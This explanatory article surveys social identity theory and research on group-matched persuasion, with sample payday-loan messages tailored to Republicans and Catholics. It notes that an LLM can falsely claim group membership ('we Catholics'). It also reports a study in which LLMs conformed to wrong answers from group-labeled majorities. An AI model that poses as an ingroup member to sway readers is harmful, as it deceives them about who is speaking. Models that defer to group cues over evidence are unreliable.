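# Social identity theory and AI persuasion matched to political and religious groups

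## Social identity theory and the ways to match a message to a group

Social identity theory is a social psychology theory about how belonging to groups shapes the way people see themselves and treat others. Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed it at the University of Bristol in the 1970s. A social identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group, such as a nation, a church or a political party. An ingroup is a group that a person sees as their own, and an outgroup is one they see themselves as outside of.

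Tajfel and Turner set out to explain favoritism and conflict between groups. Later researchers applied their ideas to persuasion, reasoning that people give more weight to what fellow group members tell them. Campaigners have long acted on the same assumption when they ask a pastor to speak for a ballot measure or a veteran to speak for a candidate. A large language model (LLM), an AI system such as GPT-4 that is trained on text and can write and converse, can now tailor a message to almost any party or denomination in seconds. Testing whether this makes the message more persuasive requires a particular kind of experiment.

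### The minimal group experiments

Tajfel and Turner's *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979) describes realistic group conflict theory as the leading account of group hostility at the time. The theory holds that groups turn against each other because their interests conflict. Muzafer Sherif based it on studies of boys at holiday camps, where two teams competed and only one could win. Tajfel's experiments removed the conflict of interest, along with nearly all the other usual features of a group.

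The participants were schoolboys aged 14 and 15. The first experiment had 64 of them, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. The boys guessed how many dots appeared on a screen, and the experimenters told each one privately that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator". In another version, the boys chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky and were told they belonged to the Klee group or the Kandinsky group. The experimenters actually assigned the labels at random, and no boy knew who else was in his group.

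Each boy then worked alone through a booklet of payoff tables. Each table offered a series of paired amounts, one for each of two other boys identified only by code number and group. The amounts stood for real money. A boy could never award anything to himself, so he had nothing to gain by favoring anyone.

The boys mostly divided the money evenly between two recipients from the same group, but favored their own group when the recipients came from different ones. The textbook publisher Lumen Learning illustrates the pattern with a boy who gives 8 points to the ingroup member and 3 to the outgroup member, when he could have given each of them 13. The ingroup member gets 5 points fewer than he would have under the even split, but 5 more than the outgroup member.

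The tables let the experimenters tell whether a boy was aiming for the largest total for the two recipients, the largest amount for the ingroup member, or the largest difference between the two. In the second series of experiments, Tajfel, Billig, Bundy and Flament (1971) found that the joint total had no significant influence on how the boys divided the money. The ingroup's own profit had some influence, and the difference between the groups had the clearest influence, even when increasing it meant less money for the ingroup member. Tajfel and Turner also counted fairness as an influential strategy, so the typical boy favored his own group but tempered this with some fairness.

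*Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory* (Hornsey, 2008) describes a 1973 experiment in which Billig and Tajfel assigned participants to groups by coin flip, to rule out the possibility that the boys had simply liked people who shared their taste in painting. The favoritism remained. Gerard and Hoyt raised a harder objection in 1974, arguing that the boys did what they thought the experimenters expected. Tajfel and Turner answered that only a tiny minority of participants had any idea of the hypothesis, and that this minority did not always act on it. Tajfel added that a mere hint about groups could as easily have set off cooperation or an even split, so if it is enough to set off competition, the ease with which it does so needs explaining. This is a fair reply, but the boys may still have been following a norm they had learned about how teams behave, which is how Tajfel's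 own group first explained the result.

The effect has held up better than many findings from its period. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup that found ingroup favoritism, to varying degrees, in all 20 countries it covered. In *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination*, Pechar and Kranton (2016) reviewed the experiments and found that the best-supported influences on how much people discriminate are how prominent the experimenter makes the group identity and which norms the experimenter brings to mind beforehand. They also warned that too much of the data comes from white, middle-class Western students.

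### From a label to an identity

Tajfel and Turner's explanation has three steps. The first is categorization. People sort themselves and others into groups, and once they see a division between "us" and "them", they exaggerate how alike the members of each group are and how much the groups differ. The second is identification, in which a person comes to see their membership as part of who they are. Tajfel and Turner insisted that being labeled a member by others is not enough for identification.

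In the last step, members compare their group with others. A group's standing is relative, so they look for a dimension on which their group comes out ahead of a relevant outgroup. The dimension varies by place. Language, for example, matters a great deal in Wales, Belgium and French Canada. In the laboratory, money was the only dimension available, which on this account is why the boys were willing to give up money to put their group ahead.

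Comparison is the step of the theory that has held up least well. Researchers once expected a favorable comparison to raise a member's self-esteem, but Jetten (2025), in *Social Identity*, reports that they have largely abandoned the idea for lack of evidence. Strong identification also does not automatically lead to bias against outsiders, which appears in competitive settings and weakens in cooperative ones. These problems do little harm to research on persuasion, because it relies mostly on categorization and identification.

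Turner and his colleagues worked out those two steps in self-categorization theory, published in 1987. They proposed that people can see themselves as unique individuals, as members of a group, or as human beings. As one of these levels becomes more prominent, the others become less so. The theory then has to explain which of a person's many group memberships becomes prominent, and when.

Salience is how much a group membership is on a person's mind in a given situation. Hogg and Reid (2006), in *Social Identity, Self-Categorization, and the Communication of Group Norms*, attribute it to accessibility and fit. A membership is accessible if the person values it and uses it often, or if something in the situation brings it to mind. It fits if it explains who is agreeing with whom, and if the people present behave as expected of their groups.

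Lea and colleagues (2007) showed how fit works in an experiment that Spears (2021) describes in *Social Influence and Group Identity*. Each discussion group consisted of a British man, a British woman, a Dutch man and a Dutch woman. When they discussed whether British food is bad, the two nationalities moved apart, each toward the view expected of it. When they discussed whether television should show more sport, the men and women moved apart instead. Someone writing to "Catholics" or "Republicans" therefore cannot assume that a reader's group membership is active, because that depends partly on the topic of the message.

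Once a membership is salient, people judge themselves and others against the group's prototype, which is the shared picture of what a typical member thinks and does. Hogg and Reid describe it as a fuzzy set of attributes, with no fixed checklist, and it shifts with the comparison. People picture vegetarians one way when they compare them with vegans and another way when they compare them with meat-eaters. The underlying rule is a ratio. A member is more prototypical the larger this number is:

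average difference from the outgroup ÷ average difference from the other ingroup members

Suppose three members of a party rate their support for a tax at 60, 70 and 80 on a 0 to 100 scale, while the rival party stands at 25. The member at 70 is 45 points from the rival and on average 10 from the other two members, which gives a ratio of 4.5. The ratio is 3.7 for the member at 80 and 2.3 for the member at 60. If the rival party stands at 95 instead, the member at 70 still has the highest ratio, at 2.5, but the member at 60 is now second at 2.3 and the member at 80 falls to 1. The member at 80 has gone from fairly typical to marginal, although nobody in the party has changed their mind. A writer who wants to sound like a typical member therefore has to consider which opponent the reader has in mind.

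Social identity theory explains how belonging to a group leads to persuasion through a process that Turner and his colleagues called depersonalization. People come to see themselves less as individuals and more as examples of the group's prototype, and they shift their own attitudes toward it.

### Identification and trust

Identification is how strongly a person feels that they belong to a group and that it matters to them. It is fairly stable, whereas salience comes and goes. A devout Baptist filling in a tax form identifies strongly with her church even if she isn't thinking about it.

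Surveys measure identification by asking people how far they agree with a set of statements. The Collective Self-Esteem Scale, which Luhtanen and Crocker published in 1992 and Lumen Learning reprints, has sixteen. They cover whether the person is a worthy member of their groups, whether they are glad to belong, whether others respect the groups, and whether the groups are "an important reflection of who I am". Some statements are worded so that agreement indicates a lower score, and researchers reverse the scores on those so that a respondent who agrees with everything does not score as a strong identifier. The statements about self-image come closest to identification as defined here. Those about reputation are less close, since a person can be devoted to a group that everyone else looks down on. Political surveys often ask only which party a person feels close to and how close. A survey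 that asks only for the party's name does not measure how strongly the person identifies with it.

In persuasion, trust is a readiness to accept what a source says as valid. Spears uses the word this way when he writes that members trust their group to provide valid information. He distinguishes this from compliance, where a person goes along with the group to win approval but privately believes something else. Surveys usually measure trust by asking people to rate a source on qualities such as honesty, knowledge and fairness, and averaging the ratings. An experiment has to measure both trust and attitude change, because a reader may trust a bishop completely and still disagree with him about taxes, or accept a good argument from a politician she thinks is dishonest.

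### Four ways to match a message

A group-matched message is tailored to the reader's group through its named source, its voice, the values it appeals to, or a shared "we". A generic message argues for the same position without this tailoring. For example, a generic message in favor of capping interest on payday loans, which are small, short-term and very expensive, might read, "Payday loans can cost 400 percent a year. The state should cap them at 36." The invented versions below tailor it to American Republicans and to Catholics.

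| Way of matching | For Republicans | For Catholics |
|---|---|---|
| Named ingroup source | The generic text, signed "Walt Denning, Republican state senator" | The generic text, signed "Bishop Alan Treece" |
| The group's voice | "Folks who get up at five to go to work shouldn't get fleeced at 400 percent. Cap it at 36." | "Pray this Lent for the family paying 400 percent on a payday loan, and ask the state for a cap of 36." |
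| The group's values | "A 400 percent loan turns a working family into a welfare case. A cap of 36 keeps people on their own feet." | "A 400 percent loan feeds on the poor and insults human dignity. The state should cap it at 36." |
| A shared "we" | "We Republicans look after our neighbors. Let's cap payday loans at 36 percent." | "We Catholics are one family, and none of us should pay 400 percent. Let us ask for a cap of 36." |

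Of the ways to match a message to a group, naming a source is the cleanest to study, because the text can stay identical. Voice hints at the speaker's group without naming it. Hogg and Reid give the example of a British accent in the United States, which leads listeners to expect stereotypically British traits, and more so the stronger the accent. In writing, idioms and references give these hints, such as a mention of the early shift or Lent.

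An appeal to values draws on the content of the group's prototype, and the writer doesn't have to belong to the group or pretend to. But it also changes the argument. The Republican version in the table is about dependence on welfare, which the generic version doesn't mention. If the Republican version persuades better, that may be because it is a better argument for any reader.

A speaker who says "we" to a group openly claims to belong to it. Hornsey notes that leaders manage their rhetoric to place themselves at the center of the group, and that those who succeed gain influence. The word can also change who counts as a member. Spears cites experiments by David and Turner in which radical feminists influenced moderate feminists when both were described as part of one feminist movement, but not when the radicals were described as an outgroup.

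Real messages combine these kinds of matching. To present a message as coming from a named source, a campaign using an LLM must get the source's agreement or lie. It can do the other kinds of matching with text alone. An LLM that writes "we Catholics" does not belong to any church, and the reader may not know that an LLM wrote the message.

### How an experiment isolates the effect of matching

Suppose researchers assign people at random to four conditions and then ask them to rate their support for the cap from 0 to 100. The control group reads nothing about loans. The others read a generic message, a matched message, or a mismatched one, which is the same message fitted to a group the reader does not belong to. The persuasive effect of a message is the difference in support between the people who read it and the control group.

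| Condition | Average support | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | – |
| Generic message | 53 | 3 |
| Mismatched message | 52 | 2 |
| Matched message | 54.5 | 4.5 |

The matched message scores 1.5 points higher than the generic one, a difference called the matching advantage or ingroup bonus. The mismatched message scores 1 point lower than the generic one, which is the outgroup penalty. The two differences add up to the 2.5-point gap between the matched and mismatched messages.

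A study that leaves out the generic message can measure only the 2.5 gap between the matched and mismatched messages. That gap would be the same if the generic message had scored 52, making it all a bonus for matching, or 54.5, making it all a penalty for mismatching. The difference matters to a campaign. If the gap is all bonus, matching messages to groups wins support that a generic message would not. If it is all penalty, the generic message does just as well and carries no risk of reaching the wrong reader. Without a control group, nobody can tell whether any of the messages moved opinion at all.

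Some precautions apply whichever conditions a study includes. Researchers should measure identification before participants read the message, because the message could change it. They can show a Republican and a Democratic version to readers from both parties, so that each text is matched for half the readers and mismatched for the other half, and any difference in quality between the texts cancels out. They also need a manipulation check, a question that tests whether participants noticed what the experiment varied, such as which party the writer seemed to support. If most participants missed the cue, researchers can learn little about matching from a result of zero.

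If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment needs about 480 people per condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the full 4.5-point effect of the matched message at the usual 5 percent significance level. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting the 1.5-point advantage from matching takes nine times as many people, about 4,400 per condition. A study with 500 readers per condition can therefore show that a matched message persuades but is far too small to test whether the matching contributed.

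## What the theory predicts about trust and persuasion, and what rival theories predict

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished informational influence, in which people accept what others say as evidence about the world, from normative influence, in which they go along with others to win approval. Turner and his colleagues thought this distinction was misleading. In their view, a claim looks valid to a person to the extent that it looks like something their own group believes, so nobody weighs information before considering who supplied it.

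### How a fellow member changes someone's mind

Turner and his colleagues called their account referent informational influence. It begins when a group membership becomes salient and a person takes on the group's norms, a process they called depersonalization. She then expects to agree with other members on anything that concerns the group, because they are people like her looking at the same facts. If one disagrees, she becomes less sure of her view. Disagreement from an outsider causes much less doubt, since she expected it.

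Suppose a Baptist who opposes a cap on payday loans reads an article in favor of one by a deacon of her own denomination. She can resolve the doubt this raises by deciding that the deacon is not much of a Baptist, or that being a Baptist has nothing to do with payday loans. If she does neither, the theory predicts that the less prototypical of the two will move toward the other's view. A deacon is closer to most people's picture of a Baptist than an ordinary churchgoer is, so she will probably move toward the deacon's view.

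According to this account, only a fellow group member can change what a person believes in private, though outsiders may get her to comply in public.

### The conformity experiments of 1990

In *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990) tested the account with three older procedures. The best known is Solomon Asch's line test from the 1950s. A participant sits with several other people and calls out which of three lines matches a fourth in length. The others work for the experimenter, and on some rounds they all give the same wrong answer. As Jetten and Hornsey (2014) recount in *The line between conformity and resistance*, people who do the task alone make mistakes less than 1 percent of the time, but 76 percent of Asch's participants went along with the wrong answer at least once.

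Abrams and colleagues varied whether the majority came from the participant's own group and whether the participant answered publicly or privately. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports conformity rates from that study of 58 percent with an ingroup majority and 8 percent with an outgroup majority.

They compare both with a rate of 32 percent when there was no group cue, which would split the 50-point gap into an ingroup bonus of 26 points and an outgroup penalty of 24. But FORRT's *Conformity*, an open-research teaching resource, gives the same 32 percent for Asch's own participants, so the baseline may come from his experiments. *The power of social influence* reports a lower average of 25 percent across 44 close replications of Asch. With that baseline, the bonus would be 33 points and the penalty 17. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the source's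 group matters, but much weaker evidence of how the gap divides between bonus and penalty.

The private answers fit the theory less well. Abrams and colleagues found that participants conformed less to the ingroup and more to the outgroup when they answered privately. Some of the public agreement with the ingroup was therefore compliance, and some of the public disagreement with the outgroup was probably a refusal to be seen siding with outsiders. In the theory's favor, being watched put pressure on participants only when the watchers were ingroup members, and participants reported more uncertainty when ingroup members contradicted them. Still, someone who reads a campaign message alone on a phone is closer to the private condition, where the ingroup's advantage in influence was smaller.

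The other two procedures had no obviously right answer. In one, participants sat in the dark and judged how far a point of light moved, although it was actually still. People who make this judgment together tend to settle on a shared estimate. The more the experimenters emphasized that the other people belonged to a different category, the less those people's estimates influenced participants. In the other procedure, two subgroups discussed an issue together, and their opinions converged less when the experimenters emphasized the difference between them.

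Later studies mostly found more conformity to ingroups than to outgroups, but the size of the difference varied. In a replication by Ušto and colleagues, included in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024), 76 political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina conformed more to an ingroup majority than to an outgroup one. In *Peer influence*, 24 participants estimated numbers of dots. They identified more strongly with ingroup members and trusted them more, but their answers matched an ingroup member's estimate only slightly more often than an outgroup member's (67.8 versus 65.4 percent). Bond and Smith's meta-analysis also found less conformity to outgroups, but according to *An fMRI study on the neural correlates of social conformity*, the difference was not statistically significant once the meta-analysis controlled for factors such as culture, gender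 and the date of the study.

Participants in these experiments had little reason to care about lines or dots. Jetten and Hornsey point out that when people are in a minority on a social issue that matters to them, they hardly conform at all, and often move away from the majority's view. Capuano and Chekroun also cover an online discussion of torture among 170 students, in which moral conviction predicted resistance to the majority in private as well as in public. Political and religious messages often concern issues of this kind.

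### Trust in unknown members

If the theory is right, people should trust a stranger from their own group even if they know nothing else about him. Psychologists usually test this with money. Brewer describes one version of the trust game in *Social Identity, Depersonalized Trust, and Social Cohesion*. One player gets $10 and can send any amount of it to a partner. The experimenter doubles what she sends. The partner can return some of that money, and the experimenter doubles what he returns. If she sends all $10 and he returns half of the resulting $20, she ends with $20 and he ends with $10. If he keeps all $20, she ends with nothing.

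Tanis and Postmes (2005), in *A social identity approach to trust*, ran an experiment with 139 participants. When participants knew only which university their partner attended, 66.7 percent trusted a partner from their own university with money, and 41.4 percent trusted one from another university. They also expected more in return from partners from their own university, and this expectation accounted for the whole difference. They did not rate these partners as more trustworthy people, but expected them to treat a fellow student well, whatever they were like in general. When participants had personal information about the partner, the gap disappeared.

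Foddy, Platow and Yamagishi (2009) examined that expectation in *Group-Based Trust in Strangers*. Participants chose whether to receive an unknown sum from an ingroup or an outgroup allocator, each of whom had the same amount to divide. They strongly preferred the ingroup allocator, even when the ingroup had the worse stereotype, but not when they believed the allocator didn't know which group they belonged to. In *Two experimental tests of trust in in-group strangers*, Platow, Foddy and colleagues also found that the preference depended on the participant and allocator each knowing the other's group. This held in both existing and minimal groups, even when participants could choose to trust nobody.

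By this logic, a Catholic byline should raise trust less than the words "we Catholics", since only the "we" shows readers that the writer knows they are Catholic. But trusting someone with money differs from believing what he says. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* describes an experiment by Karp and colleagues in which participants favored their own group when other members' decisions affected their earnings, but not when they received a fixed sum. Readers of a leaflet seldom expect a favor in return, so trust that rests on expected favors may not carry over to persuasion.

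Given the results of Tanis and Postmes, a survey that asks only whether a source seems honest could miss trust that depends on how group members treat each other. Trust based on a group label also may not last. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis, found no effect of group membership on how participants learned to trust a partner over many rounds, probably because they paid more attention to what the partner did.

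### The black sheep effect

Belonging to the reader's group can also count against a source. In the black sheep effect, people judge a bad ingroup member more harshly than an equally bad outsider. *Protecting the Ingroup* (Coull, Yzerbyt and colleagues, 2001) reviews the experiments in which Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens reported the effect in 1988. Participants evaluated a likable, neutral or unlikable person who was either Belgian, like themselves, or North African. They rated the likable Belgian higher than the likable North African, but the unlikable Belgian lower than the unlikable North African. A follow-up found this pattern only for qualities that helped define the ingroup.

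Marques and Yzerbyt studied something closer to persuasion. They gave law students good or bad speeches attributed to either a law student or a student of French. The law students' judgments were more extreme when the speaker was supposedly a law student. A clumsy message may therefore lose more than it gains from being attributed to a member of the audience's own group.

One explanation is that people protect the group's image by deciding that the offender isn't a real member. Branscombe and colleagues found the effect only among strong identifiers, and Castano and colleagues found that strong identifiers saw deviant members as less typical of the group. Coull and colleagues had 63 psychology students read about four psychologists while a tape played facts about Andorra. One of the psychologists was nervous, cold and prone to mixing up patients' records. Students who identified strongly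 with psychologists judged him more harshly. They also remembered less of what the tape played while they read about him, which suggests that they were thinking harder about him.

Later evidence is more mixed. Rullo, Presaghi and Livi (2015), in *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants*, had 52 students play a competitive game in groups and found the effect in how they rated unfair players but not in how they retaliated. Sinclair-Thompson and Hunter (2026), in *Intragroup Judgements of Norm Violators Under the Threat of COVID-19*, found that people judged ingroup rule-breakers more harshly than rule-followers, but found no evidence that social identity affected this.

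*When do we care about political neutrality?* notes that partisans tend to see unethical behavior by their own side as less serious and more justified than the same behavior by the other. They are much less forgiving of disloyalty. In *Redefining Loyalty*, Loustau and Young (2026) surveyed Democrats, Republicans who supported Donald Trump in 2024, and Republicans who supported Kamala Harris. The Trump Republicans felt no warmer toward the Harris Republicans than toward Democrats. The gap of 3 points on a scale from −100 to 100 was too small to distinguish from zero, so they treated the dissenters like outsiders but not clearly worse. All three groups felt warmer toward dissenters whom they saw as loyal and typically Republican.

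These findings are consistent if members judge an act by which side it helps. Cheating a rival helps the group, but endorsing the rival's candidate hurts it. A message that argues for a Democratic policy in a Republican voice risks looking to Republicans like help for the other side.

### Seven predictions for group-matched messages

Applied to a message that someone has fitted to a reader's group, the theory gives these predictions:

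1. Readers identify more strongly with the group after a matched message than after a generic one, because the message invites them to think as members.
2. Readers trust the source of a matched message more than the source of a generic one, and trust the source of a mismatched message less.
3. Matched messages change attitudes more than generic ones do, and mismatched messages change them less, even when readers answer in private.
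4. The matching advantage is larger among strong identifiers, for whom the membership comes to mind more easily and its norms matter more.
5. The matching advantage is larger on issues that define the group, where members most expect to agree with each other.
6. Readers judge an ingroup source who breaks a defining norm of the group more harshly than an outsider who takes the same position, and strong identifiers do so most.
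7. The matching advantage disappears when readers conclude that the writer's membership is fake.

The prediction about identification is the least certain, because one message may remind readers of their membership without strengthening their identification with the group. The prediction about fakes follows from Turner's account, since readers have no special reason to agree with a source they do not count as a member. A reader who feels deceived may respond worse than they would to a generic message. It is also unclear whether people can accept an AI writer as a member at all.

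The prediction about defining issues is hard to test because most members already share the group's view on them, which leaves a matched message little room to persuade. Members who dissent may do so from moral conviction, which makes them hard to persuade too. A fair test needs a new policy that clearly affects the group's concerns but on which members have not yet settled their opinions.

Strong identifiers should respond best to a convincing match and worst to one that breaks the group's norms. If a study's messages include both kinds, the two responses could cancel out and leave an average matching advantage near zero.

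### Four rival explanations

Several theories besides social identity theory also predict that matched messages will persuade better, for different reasons, so higher trust and more attitude change would not by themselves show that social identity contributed.

A rival theory holds that people like those who resemble them and listen to people they like. A Republican reader would then respond to a Republican writer much as she would to someone from her home town or with her taste in music. This theory could also explain some of the evidence for group-based trust. Brewer's examples of shared identity making strangers more cooperative include a 1998 study of people with the same birthday, which barely makes them a group. Researchers can tell the theories apart by keeping the source the same and changing only where the group boundary is drawn. The radical feminists influenced moderates only when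 both were described as "one movement", although they were equally similar to the moderates either way. Social identity theory predicts this change in influence, while the rival theory predicts it only if the new description also made the radicals seem more similar to the moderates.

Another possibility is that matched messages work because they appeal to values the reader already holds. An argument about self-reliance may persuade conservatives whoever makes it, which is the idea behind experiments on moral reframing. Researchers can test this by attributing a value-matched text to someone from a different group. If only the values matter, attributing a self-reliance argument to a Democrat should not make it less persuasive to Republicans, whereas social identity theory predicts that it will. The test needs an explicit source because readers may otherwise infer from the values in a text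 that its writer belongs to the group that holds them.

Psychologists who study attention to messages propose that a group label is a shortcut. A reader who lacks the time or interest to weigh an argument may assume that people on her side are usually right. Some researchers treat this as part of social identity theory. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, write that the theory predicts "heuristic acceptance" of ingroup sources. Turner instead treats a fellow member's view as real evidence, which a careful reader would also use. The two accounts therefore differ on what should happen when readers have plenty of time and a good reason to think. A shortcut should lose most of its effect, while influence of Turner's kind should survive. The students who missed facts about Andorra are evidence against a pure shortcut view, since membership made them think harder,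 but they were judging a bad psychologist rather than weighing an argument.

Soffer and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 12 LLMs, which answered questions after seeing wrong answers from other participants. With no group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time. The rate rose to 16.7 percent when the majority shared the model's group and fell to 7.6 percent when it did not. When the researchers told the models to reason before answering, the rates fell to 6.7, 8.1 and 5.6 percent, respectively, and the average group effects were no longer statistically significant. The labels acted much like shortcuts for the models, and the same design would help test whether they do so for people.

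The last rival theory holds that people change their minds when they meet good reasons they had not considered, regardless of the source. The clearest test is to give readers the same text attributed to different sources. If only arguments matter, the attribution should make no difference. Abrams and colleagues' study of discussion groups is already evidence against the extreme version of this theory, since emphasizing the division between two subgroups made their opinions converge less.

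In an extreme version of Turner's position, information persuades readers only when they share a group with its source. If an unsigned generic message persuades readers, that is hard to explain under this version. A defender could answer that readers saw the writer as a fellow citizen or a fellow human being, and the theory does allow for groups that broad. But if researchers can always find a shared group after the fact, no result could count against the theory, so they need to specify beforehand which group they expect to matter.

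### How much of the effect runs through trust

Social identity theory also predicts that matching a message to a group raises trust, which in turn changes attitudes. Researchers call a variable in the middle of such a chain a mediator. In *When trust goes wrong*, Cruwys, Greenaway and colleagues propose a similar chain for risky behavior, in which shared group membership leads to trust and trust makes a risk seem smaller.

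Let *a* be the number of points by which matching raises trust, compared with a generic message. Let *b* be the extra attitude change that comes with each additional point of trust, among readers who got the same kind of message. In a simple linear model,

effect through trust = *a* × *b*

matching advantage = (*a* × *b*) + whatever matching does by other routes

Suppose the matching advantage is 1.5 points of attitude change. If matching raises trust by 5 points and each point of trust adds 0.2 points of attitude change, trust accounts for 5 × 0.2 = 1 point of the advantage. The other 0.5 points come from something else, perhaps a better argument. If matching instead raises trust by 8 points among strong identifiers and 2 points among weak identifiers, trust accounts for 1.6 points of attitude change among strong identifiers and 0.4 among weak ones, consistent with the prediction that the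 effect through trust is larger for strong identifiers.

Group membership persuades through trust only if it raises trust in the source (*a*) and that trust increases agreement (*b*). In the experiment by Tanis and Postmes, group membership did not change how trustworthy partners seemed, so *a* was about zero for that rating, and so was the effect through it, however large *b* might be. Expected return did differ between the groups, and it mediated the effect. The second link, *b*, is zero when readers trust a source more but agree with it no more than before.

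Random assignment makes the estimate of *a* fair, because chance alone decides who reads the matched message, but it does not do the same for *b*. Readers who already favored the cap may rate its advocate as more trustworthy, which makes trust look like a cause of their opinion when it is partly a result. If that accounts for half of the 0.2, the route through trust is worth 0.5 points instead of 1. It helps to measure attitudes both before and after the message. A stronger test changes trust directly, for example by telling randomly chosen readers that the writer's past claims have proved accurate.

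## Experiments with human sources and human-written political messages

Long before LLMs could write political messages, psychologists and political scientists tested the theory's predictions with messages written by people. The early experiments used a few dozen students each and found that a source's group could shift opinion by 30 or 40 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Later experiments with thousands of adults found differences about a tenth as large. A 2-point advantage for a matched AI message would be much smaller than the early effects but similar to the later ones.

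### Ingroup sources in the laboratory

In *Processing of Persuasive In-Group Messages* (1990), Diane Mackie, Leila Worth and Arlene Asuncion gave students arguments for abolishing the SAT, a test that American colleges use in admissions. The arguments supposedly came from a student at the participants' own university or at another one. The student from their own university was more persuasive, but only when the arguments were strong. According to Wyer's *Selective Self-Categorization* (2010), Mackie and colleagues concluded that people read ingroup messages more carefully, which makes the source more persuasive only if the arguments are good. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people use group labels as a shortcut to avoid reading the arguments.

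In 1992, Mackie, Gastardo-Conaco and Skelly found that participants who knew in advance which position the source would take used the source's group as a shortcut and paid little attention to the arguments. Those who didn't know the position read the message closely, apparently because they had to in order to learn where their group stood. A message that opens with "We Republicans support the cap" may therefore win some agreement before the reader reaches its reasons, and weak reasons would do it less harm.

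Wyer's own first experiment tested whether the group has to be relevant to the topic. The participants were 95 students at the University of Illinois, 39 of them Republicans and 56 Democrats. Each read a message from one of the two parties, arguing for or against either legalizing euthanasia or requiring five years of credits for a college degree instead of four. They then rated their support for the change from −3 to +3. On the degree requirement, the party behind the message made no significant difference. On euthanasia it made a very large one:

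| Message | Support after reading it from own party | Support after reading it from the other party |
|---|---|---|
| For legalizing euthanasia | 1.69 | −0.88 |
| Against legalizing euthanasia | 0.00 | 1.75 |

The gaps are equivalent to 43 and 29 points on a 0 to 100 scale, but their true size is very uncertain because each number is based on only about 12 students. Wyer also had no control group or generic message. Students who read the other party's case against euthanasia ended up the most favorable to euthanasia, which could mean that they reacted against the message or that they already favored euthanasia.

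The experiment was also an early test of whether trust explains the effect. Wyer combined ratings of the message's strength and persuasiveness with ratings of the source's knowledge and trustworthiness. On euthanasia, this score was 1.21 for the students' own party and −0.03 for the other party, but the ratings did not explain the difference in attitudes. This may be partly because of the analysis. Trust in a source should raise support for euthanasia when the message favors it and lower support when the message opposes it, so the two relationships would cancel out in an analysis that pools the messages. Wyer checked whether the relationship depended on the message's position and found no sign that it did, but a sample of 95 could detect only a large difference.

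Strength of identification may matter as well as relevance. Wyer cites McGarty, Haslam and colleagues (1994) among the evidence that people's attitudes follow a group's more closely when they identify with it more strongly.

### Cohen's welfare experiments

A party cue is a statement of where a party or its leaders stand on an issue, with or without an argument. Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, ran the best-known experiments on party cues. He recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong feelings about welfare and told them he was studying memory. Each read a realistic newspaper report on an invented state welfare proposal. One version of the proposal was more generous than any program in the country. It paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child and added food stamps, full medical insurance and college tuition. The other was harsher than any real program, paying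 $250 a month and ending all aid after 18 months. In the report, either 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans supported the proposal, or the reverse.

On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated the proposal 5.46 when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Democrats did. These gaps come to 39 and 47 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Whether the proposal was generous or harsh had no significant effect on which side supported it.

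Each party was also more persuasive when it took an unexpected position. Republican backing, for example, increased support for the generous plan more than for the harsh one. This seems to contradict the prediction that members punish an ingroup source who breaks the group's norms. The prediction probably doesn't apply here because 95 percent of a party's lawmakers can change a norm that a lone dissenter would only break.

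Cohen's second experiment, with 54 liberals, included some who read the proposal without learning either party's view. This gives a rough idea of how much of the gap came from Democratic backing raising support and how much from Republican backing lowering it. The harsh plan scored 3.31 on its own and 5.00 with Democratic backing, a gain of 28 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The generous plan scored 4.75 on its own and 3.20 with Republican backing, a loss of 26 points. Democratic backing always came with Republican opposition, so some of the gain may have come from disagreeing with Republicans. The report participants read also quoted politicians' arguments. In a follow-up with 29 liberals, Cohen left the quotations out, and Democratic opposition still lowered support for the generous plan by 19 points.

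The participants were committed partisans judging a policy none of them had heard of. Cohen expected party cues to have much less effect on issues such as abortion, where people already know which values are at stake.

The students also did not realize how much their party had influenced them. When Cohen asked them in the first experiment what had contributed to their attitude, they rated the details of the proposal 5.71 out of 7 and the beliefs of "the typical Democrat or Republican" 3.25. Researchers therefore cannot test whether matching works by asking readers if it affected them.

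### Whether party cues replace thinking

Cohen's students might have seen the party's name and stopped reading. His third experiment tested this by having 28 conservatives read both plans side by side. Without party cues, they preferred the harsh plan (4.71 versus 3.00). When they learned that Republicans supported the generous plan and Democrats the harsh one, they preferred the generous plan (5.00 versus 3.57).

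The students who got the cues reported reading just as carefully as the others. They listed an average of 6.5 thoughts, compared with 7.5 for the others, and remembered 9.8 details of the plans, compared with 10.1. None of these differences was statistically significant, although groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate drop in effort. Cohen's fourth experiment pointed to another explanation. Knowing the party's position changed what students assumed the policy would do and which moral values they associated with it.

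Tappin and Mckay (2026) tested the shortcut theory in two large experiments, reported in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*. They found that information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but effortful thinking alone did not. The theory predicts that both should, so the results support only part of it. People rely on their party partly because they lack information, which they don't gain by thinking harder.

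The size of the influence is much less settled than its existence. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, note that estimates differ widely between studies. In their experiment, about half of the influence remained three days later. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that party cues in real news coverage barely changed most people's policy views. Real articles usually cover policies that readers have already heard of, and they seldom report that 95 percent of a party agrees.

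### Arguments against the party leader's position

If a party's position outweighs everything else, arguments should stop working once people know that their own side disagrees with those arguments. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) similarly summarize earlier research as showing that good information usually persuades people, but only when there are no strong cues about the sender's group.

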